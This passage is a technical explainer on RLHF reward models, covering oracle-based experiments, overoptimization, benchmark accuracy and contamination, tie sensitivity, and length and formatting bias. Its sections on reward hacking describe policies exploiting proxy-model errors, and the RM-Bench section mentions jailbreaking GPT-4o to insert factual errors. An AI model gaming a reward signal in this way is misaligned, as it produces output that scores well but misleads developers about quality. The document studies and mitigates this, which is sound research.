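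Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using 50,000 prompts and at most 50,000 labels. They measured win rate as how often the Skywork oracle scored a model's summary higher than a reference summary. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels as ordinary online DPO to reach a given win rate, and its final win rate was higher. It also beat APL and XPO, two earlier methods for choosing informative responses.

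This experiment would have been nearly impossible with people. In the main comparison, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested 33 combinations of method, loss function and policy size, running each three times. At up to 50,000 labels per run, they needed as many as 5 million labels, which would have taken Skywork's own annotators more than 30 years at their usual pace. The reward model that replaced people still needed a server with 16 A100 GPUs, and the whole project used the equivalent of about two years of computing time on a single A100.

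Liu, Chen and colleagues then replaced the Skywork oracle with GPT-4o-mini, whose choices are less predictable. SEA still came out ahead, but XPO now finished above APL, reversing their earlier order. With the small policy, APL had learned faster than ordinary online DPO under the Skywork oracle. With GPT-4o-mini it started fast, but online DPO eventually overtook it. The first experiment correctly identified which of APL and XPO suited the Skywork model better, but that result didn't carry over to another judge.

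### Protecting the policy from the proxy's errors

Other researchers use the design of Gao and colleagues to look for ways to delay or prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues considered iterated RLHF, in which developers periodically collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and train a new proxy. They calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds should add β × d × log k to the oracle's score in reinforcement learning. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 × β × d. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. They did not test the prediction.

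The developers can also train an ensemble of proxies and reward the policy with their average score minus a penalty for disagreement, so a response that only one proxy scores highly gets little reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found that this reduces overoptimization in experiments with an oracle but fails when all the proxies make the same mistake.

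Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one proxy. In their version of reinforcement learning, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the advantage of each response is its proxy score minus the average score of the eight. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the proxy gives a bad response a positive advantage, training reinforces that response.

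The method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily that sign could flip. A scalar reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of features, so there is a simple formula for the smallest change in the weights that would bring a response's advantage to zero:

Δ = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

A response with a small Δ has either a score close to the average or unusual features, so the sign of its advantage could easily flip. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold set from the current batch. Responses with Δ well above ε keep most of their weight, while those with Δ below ε get a negative weight, which reverses the direction in which training pushes them.

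Ono and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They used version 0.2 of the 8B Skywork model as the oracle for the smaller policies. For the larger ones they used GPT-4.1 Nano, because the oracle had to be more capable than the proxy. The table gives the percentage of the trained policies' responses that the oracle preferred to a reference answer.

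| Policy and task | Oracle | Before RL | Standard RL | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | Skywork | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Skywork | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Skywork | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | GPT-4.1 Nano | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
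| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | GPT-4.1 Nano | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, though in the last two rows its lead is within the variation between runs. In the other setting it clearly lost to BSPO, which keeps the policy close to responses it would already have written. On summaries with the 1B policy, the ensemble's win rate was only 6.1%, well below the starting model's, and using larger proxies in the ensemble didn't help.

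The most striking gap, 60.0 against 21.0 in the first row, depends on when training stopped. Standard reinforcement learning averaged 55.8 at its best point, before overoptimization set in, compared with 62.1 for SignCert-PO. So most of the 39-point gap comes from continuing standard training long past its best point. SignCert-PO still has an advantage, because developers without an oracle can't easily tell when to stop. But developers who could check the policy against real preferences during training would gain only about six points by using SignCert-PO.

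Retraining the proxy during the run to keep it accurate as the policy changed also closed most of the gap. Standard reinforcement learning with this technique finished at 57.6, although Ono and colleagues ran that test only once. The result fits the prediction that an up-to-date proxy delays overoptimization.

Ono and colleagues made the comparison somewhat less realistic by choosing each method's settings using its oracle win rate on the evaluation prompts. Because they tuned every method this way, SignCert-PO had no special access to the oracle, but in practice there is no oracle to consult. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings, but not how well it would do with settings chosen from the proxy alone.

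### Mean score or win rate?

PILAF's results are mean scores, whereas those of SEA and SignCert-PO are mostly win rates. The two measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose an oracle scores two policies on five prompts:

| Prompt | Policy A | Policy B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| 5 | −8.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
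| Mean | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

Policy B's mean score is 0.8 points higher, but policy A scores higher on four of the five prompts. The fifth prompt has a much wider range of scores than the others, and that prompt alone determines which policy has the higher mean. If we convert each difference in the oracle's scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and average the five, the predicted chance that annotators would pick A's response is 49.8%, practically a tie.

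Which measure is best depends on what the 6-point gap means. If policy A gave dangerous advice on prompt 5, that failure should outweigh four slight improvements. But large gaps are the least reliable part of a reward model's scale. A difference of 6 already corresponds to a 99.8% chance of being preferred. Doubling it to 12 raises that chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the training labels provide little evidence to distinguish the two gaps, yet it doubles the prompt's effect on the mean.

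Normalizing the scores helps only if it is done separately for each prompt. Rescaling all of the oracle's scores together, as Gao and colleagues did, leaves the influence of prompt 5 unchanged. A researcher could instead divide each difference by the typical spread of scores on that prompt. With a spread of 0.5 on the first four prompts and 6 on the last, the differences become +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1, and policy A leads by 0.6 on average. But prompts on which all responses are about equally good then count as much as prompts on which some responses fail badly. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides by the spread during training. The variant Ono and colleagues used omits this step because dividing biases the updates.

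Win rates avoid the problem of scale because they depend only on which response scores higher. For the same reason, a policy can raise its win rate through many tiny improvements while its worst answers get worse. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Against weak reference answers, good policies all get similar, high win rates. In Ono and colleagues' table, for example, three methods fall between 89.9% and 91.2%. Comparing the policies with each other would separate them better.

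A win rate also depends on the oracle. The same 1B policy, trained with SignCert-PO, won 60.0% of its comparisons with the Skywork model as oracle and 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano. Comparing the first three rows of that table with the last three therefore can't show whether larger policies write better summaries. Ono and colleagues also report that SignCert-PO raised the 1B policy's mean score from −12.7 to −8.4 and its win rate from 21% to 60%. Because both measures improved, a handful of prompts with extreme scores probably didn't produce the improvement.

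## How often do the scores agree with people and with correct answers?

The results of an experiment that uses a Skywork model as its oracle apply to people only to the extent that the model and people make the same choices. Researchers estimate this agreement with benchmarks, which are collections of prompts for which someone has already determined which response is better. The reward model scores the responses, and its accuracy is how often the better one gets the higher score. The score scale has no zero point, but this doesn't affect accuracy because the responses being compared answer the same prompt.

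### What the benchmarks test

"Better" can mean that somebody preferred the response, that it contains the right answer, or that GPT-4 gave it a higher rating.

| Benchmark | Task for the reward model | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two responses in 2,985 comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning | The benchmark's authors, who built the pairs semi-automatically from 23 sources and then checked them |
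| RewardBench 2 | Pick the best of several responses to new prompts written by people | A criterion for each category, such as factual accuracy or obeying a precise instruction |
| PPE Preference | Predict 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena | The visitor who voted |
| PPE Correctness | Tell right from wrong among 32 responses per prompt, in maths, coding, knowledge, science and instruction following | An answer key or an automatic check |
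| RMB | Pick the more helpful or less harmful response, in 49 kinds of everyday task | GPT-4's ratings, which people verified |
| JudgeBench | Tell right from wrong on hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | The correct answer |

Skywork also reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a reward model from substance.

Of the six benchmarks in the table, only PPE Preference consists of choices that ordinary users made for themselves, so it comes closest to what RLHF researchers usually mean by human preferences. High accuracy on PPE Correctness or JudgeBench shows that a model can recognize correct answers, but people sometimes prefer wrong ones.

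RewardBench is the oldest of these benchmarks and the one developers quote most often. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the RewardBench paper doesn't describe its manual checks in detail and acknowledges that the reasoning section may contain spurious correlations. A reward model could therefore pick the right responses in that section by relying on those correlations instead of judging whether the responses are correct.

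### The two generations compared

All the figures below come from Skywork's own paper. They are percentages.

| Benchmark | 8B, version 0.2 (2024) | V2 8B (2025) | V2 8B-40M (2025) | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| PPE Preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 67.1 |
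| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 73.8 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 59.8 |

The two generations score similarly on RewardBench but differ on the Arena votes, where guessing would get 50%. The 2024 8B model, which replaced human annotators in the PILAF and SEA experiments, agrees with only 62.2% of those votes, while V2 8B agrees with more than 75%.

How much this matters depends on whether the oracle's errors are random or consistently favour one policy, which an accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose people prefer policy A's response on 60% of prompts, and the oracle's disagreements with them are random. An oracle that agrees with people 62.2% of the time would then give policy A a win rate of 52.4%, and one that agrees 77.3% of the time would give it 55.5%. Random errors shrink a real difference without reversing it, and a researcher can compensate by using more prompts. Errors that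 consistently favour one policy, for example because it writes longer answers, can create a false difference.

A high RewardBench score is also a poor predictor of scores on the other benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a derivative of the 27B Skywork model, scores 94.4 on RewardBench but 52.3 on PPE Preference, barely better than guessing. Skywork's developers compared 31 leading open models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably do better on other benchmarks than those scoring about 80.

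V2 is weaker in some areas than its overall averages suggest. On RewardBench 2, V2 8B scores 96.7 in safety but only 66.2 in precise instruction following, which tests whether a response obeys an exact instruction in the prompt. The original 8B model of 2024 scored 42.5 in that category. On JudgeBench, V2 8B beats OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, on knowledge questions (76.6 against 67.5) but trails it in coding (78.6 against 100). The coding gap is unsurprising, because o3-mini can work through a program before answering, while a scalar reward model has only a single pass.

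### How high could the scores go?

People often disagree with each other, so no model can predict every vote. The contractors OpenAI hired for its RLHF work agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied PILAF's prompts.

They also analysed two datasets with several human judgments per item. In a version of HelpSteer2, annotators' helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and about 24% of responses received both low and high scores. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when judging overall quality but agreed completely on 87% when judging harmlessness. The limit on a reward model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on what people are judging.

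That limit isn't the same as the rate at which people agree. Suppose a share q of people would pick response A over response B. Two people chosen at random make the same choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If a share q of people prefer the first of two responses, a model that always picks the response most people prefer will agree with a random person with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. When q is 80%, the model agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree with each other 68% of the time, because the model never picks the response that the minority prefers and a person sometimes does.

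For a whole dataset in which two people agree at an average rate of a, the best possible accuracy lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The limit is between 63% and 75% when agreement is 63%, between 73% and 84% when it is 73%, and between 77% and 87% when it is 77%. The upper value in each range applies if opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair. The lower value applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

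The 40M model could score 79.8% on PPE Preference only if two Arena visitors would agree with each other at least 68% of the time. If they agree about as often as OpenAI's contractors did, the 40M model may already be close to the highest possible score. The 2024 model scored 62.2%, which is clearly not close to that limit.

Skywork's developers also compared their models' judgments directly with people's. On an internal test set, V2 8B agreed with human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71.0% for the V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Because the test set is internal, outsiders can't repeat the comparison. If its annotators used search engines and AI assistants, as the gold-label annotators did, the 81.2% measures agreement with checked judgments rather than quick ones.

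The direct evidence on the 2024 8B model is less favourable. In Skywork's filtering test, people agreed with 69% of the pairs this model kept but only 57% of those it flipped. When the model contradicted a public label, people therefore sided with the model only slightly more often than with the label. The reward model that Skywork trained on human-verified pairs did much better, at 84% for kept pairs and 88% for flipped pairs.

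### Benchmark prompts in the training data

All these accuracies are reliable only if the reward model wasn't trained on the test data. In autumn 2024, while the 27B Skywork model held first place on RewardBench, its maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork training data seemed to overlap with the benchmark's.

The overlapping prompts were in Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose questions Llama 3.1 405B had generated. The maintainers suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that Llama then reproduced them when generating questions. Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script, which searches for shared runs of seven or more words, on their own data and two other popular datasets.

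| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For version 0.2, Liu and colleagues retrained both models without the matching Magpie Ultra pairs. This removed over 90% of the matching training prompts but reduced the number of affected RewardBench prompts by only about a third. They describe the remaining matches as scattered and probably harmless.

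After the data was cleaned, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Cleaning should have lowered the scores if the overlap had inflated them. Retraining without any of the matching pairs gave almost the same results.

A plausible reason the overlap didn't help is that RewardBench tests which response a model prefers, and the Magpie pairs shared only its prompts. Their responses came from Llama and their labels from ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. The improvement is too small to support a firm conclusion, especially as the team used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs. Across seven benchmarks, the cleaned 8B model averages a point less than the original (69.1 against 70.1), while the cleaned 27B model averages slightly more (71.2 against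 70.5).

For V2, the developers removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with any benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to discard coincidental matches, and found no real overlap among the rest.

### The five-letter test

Zhilin Wang doubted V2's results as soon as they appeared in July 2025. The 40M model had set records on all seven benchmarks, even though some of them barely correlate with each other (the correlation between PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 was 0.03). He found the JudgeBench result particularly suspicious, because a reward model that uses about as much computation as generating one token was competing with reasoning models that generate thousands. It also seemed odd that V2 8B, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8, while the version Skywork built on the newer Qwen3 8B with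 the same preference data averaged 79.3.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang looked for indirect evidence because Skywork hadn't released the data. JudgeBench's knowledge section has 154 multiple-choice questions, each with a right and a wrong response. The prompts end with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which makes answers easy to extract automatically but has nothing to do with the question. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the responses. Each response still gave its answer as a single letter, so a model that judged the content should have done about as well as before.

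| Model | Original accuracy | Without the five letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 8B-40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Every model lost accuracy, perhaps because the repeated letters make the final answer easier to find. Four of the five lost about five points, but the 40M model lost nearly three times as much, and its lead over the ordinary V2 model disappeared. This suggests that the 40M model learned something specific to the wording of these questions from the 14 million extra pairs in its training data. If so, part of its advantage on JudgeBench comes from familiarity with that wording rather than from better judgment.

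The test doesn't prove that JudgeBench questions were in the training data. Pairs from another source with the same instruction could have had the same effect. The sample is also small. The 40M model lost a net 21 questions and V2 8B lost 7, a difference of about two and a half standard errors if no verdicts changed in the other direction, and less if some did. Zhilin Wang says that the design is imperfect and the evidence not definitive. His test also covers only one section of one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the 40M model's 79.8% on the Arena votes is inflated. The ordinary V2 8B model did no worse on the test than its predecessors.

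Skywork's search for shared word sequences doesn't rule out Zhilin Wang's concern. He points out that a language model can easily paraphrase a question, and that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question may be enough to hide a match. He also complained that the paper didn't test policies trained with the models. The paper now includes such a test, but a policy's results can't show what was in the reward model's training data.

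Zhilin Wang found another problem in how Skywork calculated its JudgeBench scores. The developers averaged the scores of the four subject areas, whereas the benchmark's official method gives every question equal weight. Under Skywork's method, o3-mini at its highest setting ranks first, with 86.2 to the 40M model's 83.4, but under the official method the 40M model ranks first, with about 82 to o3-mini's 80.9.

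He thinks the underlying problem is incentives. Nearly all the benchmarks publish their questions and labels, so any developer can train on them, deliberately or not. Outsiders can catch this only if the developer publishes the training data, which puts the most open developers at a disadvantage. His proposed remedies include benchmarks with secret questions and leaderboards that mark which models have public training data.

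### Equally good answers

Most benchmarks contain only comparisons in which one answer is better, but real prompts often have many equally good answers. A scalar reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score, so it ranks even equally good answers.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give the example of a prompt that asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic, perhaps the winner most people would think of first, won the men's singles, and Robert Farah won the men's doubles with Juan Sebastián Cabal, so either name is correct. A 2024 Skywork model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, −18.8, slightly above Farah. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers implies odds of about 66 million to one in favour of Djokovic.

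Viswanathan and colleagues measure two abilities separately. Both depend on a tolerance ε, the largest score difference that still counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, if a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, if a and b are equally good)

A reward model with low specificity has been called oversensitive. Standard accuracy figures don't measure this because they include only pairs with a preferred response. If a fifth of the pairs in real use were ties, a model that ranked all the others correctly but never gave equal scores would be right 80% of the time.

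A simplified model shows why choosing a larger tolerance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the quality of responses comes in levels one point apart, and a response's score is its level plus an error anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The errors are too small to put a worse response above a better one, so this reward model would get full marks on RewardBench. For responses on neighbouring levels, with ε between 0 and 1, Viswanathan and colleagues derive

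discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε × (2 − ε)

With no tolerance (ε = 0), discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. Raising ε improves specificity but makes the model miss real differences. The average of the two measures is highest at ε = 2/3, where it reaches 5/6. Rounding every score to the nearest level would make both perfect, but this requires knowing where the levels are.

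For real reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the levels by clustering. To measure how stable each response's score is, they score the response several times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units. They then group responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount (10 points for the Skywork models) and replace each score with its group's rank. The table shows the effect on the Ties section of RewardBench 2, whose prompts have several correct answers. GRM is another open reward model. The tolerance is a tenth of the spread of scores on each prompt.

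| Model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | RewardBench 2's own Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Before clustering, both Skywork models almost always score correct answers above wrong ones, but they give equally correct answers clearly different scores more than half the time. V2 is hardly better than V1 in this respect, despite its much higher accuracy on most benchmarks.

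Clustering raises specificity in every case, though by only about five points for Skywork V2. It lowers all four models' scores on RewardBench 2. That benchmark gives 60% of the score's weight to whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, which fails when clustering puts a right and a wrong answer in the same group, as it sometimes does. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Viswanathan and colleagues object that this still permits considerable oversensitivity. Whether specificity or the RewardBench 2 score is more useful depends on whether false distinctions or missed ones do more damage, and that may differ between using a reward model to choose a single answer and using it for training.

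Oversensitivity matters for experiments that copy the design of Gao and colleagues. An oracle that labels pairs by a fixed rule labels one response as better even when both are equally good. If an irrelevant feature consistently decides these ties, the proxy will learn to reward that feature.

Another solution is to replace the single score with a range of scores. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model refines random noise into a score, so each run on the same response can give a different result. The scores from 32 runs show how uncertain the model is about a response. These scores formed separate clusters for 38% of responses on which annotators nearly agreed about helpfulness, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. Skipping the 30% of RMB helpfulness comparisons the model was least sure about raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary scalar model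 can also skip comparisons, but it can judge its uncertainty only by how close the two scores are.

### Specialized metrics and newer reward models

Researchers in translation and summarization were building models to score text, which they call metrics, long before RLHF became popular. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do the same job and that the two fields ignore each other's work. He found that fewer than 10% of citations in either field went to work in the other.

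To show what reward model researchers may be missing, one researcher ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward model benchmark. In a set of difficult cases, the metric had to pick the translation that human raters had scored higher.

| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
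| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Despite being a small, old model, CometKiwi was clearly the best of the three at judging translations into Chinese and nearly tied for first on translations into German. It was the worst on translations into English, by a wide margin when the source text was Chinese. The results support checking a specialized metric before trusting a general judge, but they don't show that metrics are better overall.

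In a second experiment, Gehrmann asked several language models whether a summary's claims came from the article it summarized. Their answers correlated with human judgments at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on the same kind of data. Human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, probably because the two models rely on the same features of the text. Both experiments prompted general language models, and a scalar model like Skywork's might do better or worse.

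Gehrmann also questions whether general benchmarks for reward models make sense. For example, the requests an assistant should refuse depend on its purpose and on the policies of the organization that runs it. A reward model that suits one company may therefore deserve a low score from another.

V2 still did well in a comparison that Wang and colleagues published at the end of September 2026. The V2 model built on Qwen3 8B averaged 76.9 over six benchmarks, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68.5, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model at 67.8 and Wang and colleagues' own newer diffusion model at 66.2. They left out the V2 models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which score higher than the Qwen3 8B model in Skywork's tests.

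Wang and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because they took most of the scores for existing models from Skywork's paper. Scores for the same model can differ widely between the two papers. ArmoRM, for example, scores 59.7 on JudgeBench in Skywork's paper and 53.2 in theirs. They also trained their model on far less preference data than Skywork used for V2. The only general-purpose judges they included, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the comparison can't show whether V2 would still beat a current frontier model prompted as a judge.

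## Do the scores favour long and heavily formatted answers?

Reward models often score longer and more heavily formatted answers higher than their content warrants, although the effect varies widely and some newer models have the opposite bias. When researchers use a reward model with a length bias in place of human judges, a training method can score higher merely because it makes the policy write longer answers.

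### How the bias arises

OpenAssistant is a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In 66% of its test pairs the chosen response is the longer one, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues report in *ODIN* (2024). A reward model that only compared lengths would therefore be right about two thirds of the time. To minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, it would give the longer response a lead of

log(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66 points

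which cuts the average loss from 0.693 to 0.641. A network can detect length easily, whereas finding a factual error takes knowledge. Length remains useful in training for as long as it predicts labels that the model can't yet predict from the content, so weak judges of content have the most to gain from it.

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on this dataset, starting from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its accuracy was 70.1%, only four percentage points better than always picking the longer response. It was right on 86.8% of the pairs where people had chosen the longer response and 39.3% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter one.

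Longer answers often contain more useful detail. Adding a warning about interactions to an answer about a drug dose makes it longer and better, and a reward model should score it higher. A preference for length becomes a bias when padding raises the score, or when extra length outweighs an error.

A raw correlation between score and length can't separate the two. Suppose that

score = a × quality + b × length + noise

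Only b is bias. But the slope from a regression of score on length alone is

b + a × cov(quality, length) / var(length)

If a reward model gives one point for each point of real quality (a = 1) and nothing for length itself (b = 0), its scores will still rise by 0.3 points per 100 words on data where every extra 100 words comes with 0.3 points of real quality. A model that adds 0.3 points for every 100 words of padding will show the same slope on data where length and quality are unrelated.

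Pooling responses to different prompts makes the correlation between score and length even harder to interpret, because each prompt has its own arbitrary offset. If prompts that call for essays happen to have high offsets, score and length will correlate across the dataset even if length has no effect on how the model ranks answers to the same prompt.

### Tests that separate length from quality

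The cleanest test for length bias changes an answer's length while keeping its content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school arithmetic problems in *One Bias After Another*, a study of several biases in five reward models. They took a correct answer of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184, then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or expanded.

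All five models, three of them Skywork V2 models, failed this test. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers who curated their data to remove a preference for verbosity overcorrected. Rewriting answers is an imperfect method because the model that lengthens an answer may also change its tone or introduce mistakes.

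Regression takes less work because it uses existing responses. The researcher controls for a measure of quality, such as correctness or a human rating, and tests whether length still predicts the score. The result depends on that measure. A right-or-wrong label doesn't record whether an explanation is clear or complete, so if longer answers are also clearer, the length coefficient will include the effect of clarity and look like bias.

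*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares reward models' accuracy on RewardBench pairs in which the better answer is longer with their accuracy on pairs in which it is shorter. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, was right on 95.1% of pairs when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 96.7% and 95.7%.

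They found similar gaps for formatting. FsfairX was right 93.2% of the time when the preferred response had more paragraph breaks and 75.6% when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% and 71.1%. Longer responses tend to have more of both, so these gaps partly reflect length. The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty, and comparing existing pairs can't rule that out.

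### RM-Bench, step by step

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, combined controlled rewriting with pairs in which the better answer looks worse. They built the benchmark as follows:

1. They collected prompts in four areas: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for maths and 228 for code.
2. They obtained a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered several times, and they kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. People then checked both versions. For safety, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.
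3. They produced each answer in three styles. GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain version, and then summarize that to get a concise one.
4. They had each reward model score all six versions and compared every correct version with every incorrect one.

This gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three levels of difficulty:

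| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In one example, the reward model URM gives 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises it to 4.66.

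A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate at all three levels, while one that judged by style alone would be right on 100% of easy comparisons, 50% of normal ones and none of the hard ones. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and the first release of the 8B Skywork model had the highest average accuracy. It was still right on only 46.6% of hard comparisons, and its accuracy on these fell to 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code.

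*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives results for the later models:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, version 0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2 8B (Llama 3.1) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| V2 8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The 27B model's hard accuracy is 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. It can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it scores the right answer higher 71.9% of the time when the styles match. In most hard comparisons, the wrong answer's style adds more to its score than the error takes away.

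We can estimate the effects of correctness and style by assuming that score gaps follow a normal distribution and that a more elaborate style adds a fixed amount. For the 27B model, correctness then adds about 0.6 standard deviations and style about 0.7. For V2 8B, correctness adds about 1.6 and style about 0.4. V2's high accuracy on hard comparisons therefore comes mostly from recognizing correct answers better. V2 would still be right on roughly 80% of them if its style effect were as large as the 27B model's.

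The 8B model of version 0.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because it does worse on easy comparisons than on normal ones. That could happen if it scores elaborate answers higher on some prompts and plain answers higher on others, so that style often overrides correctness in either direction. The first release of the same model scored 89.0 on easy comparisons, so the version may matter, although a different team measured that score.

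The base model matters too. Skywork trained the two ordinary 8B models of V2 on the same preference data, but the one built on Qwen3 gets twice as many hard comparisons wrong as the one built on Llama 3.1. Not every model favours elaborate answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested the implicit reward of SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter chat model, and found that it was right on 57.5% of easy comparisons and 69.4% of hard ones.

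In RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the incorrect answers with Markdown average 489. Two policies trained from the same starting model will rarely differ that much, so most experiments involve less extreme comparisons. It is also uncertain how well RM-Bench accuracy predicts training results. Across four reward models and several tasks, it correlated with the performance of the resulting policies at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

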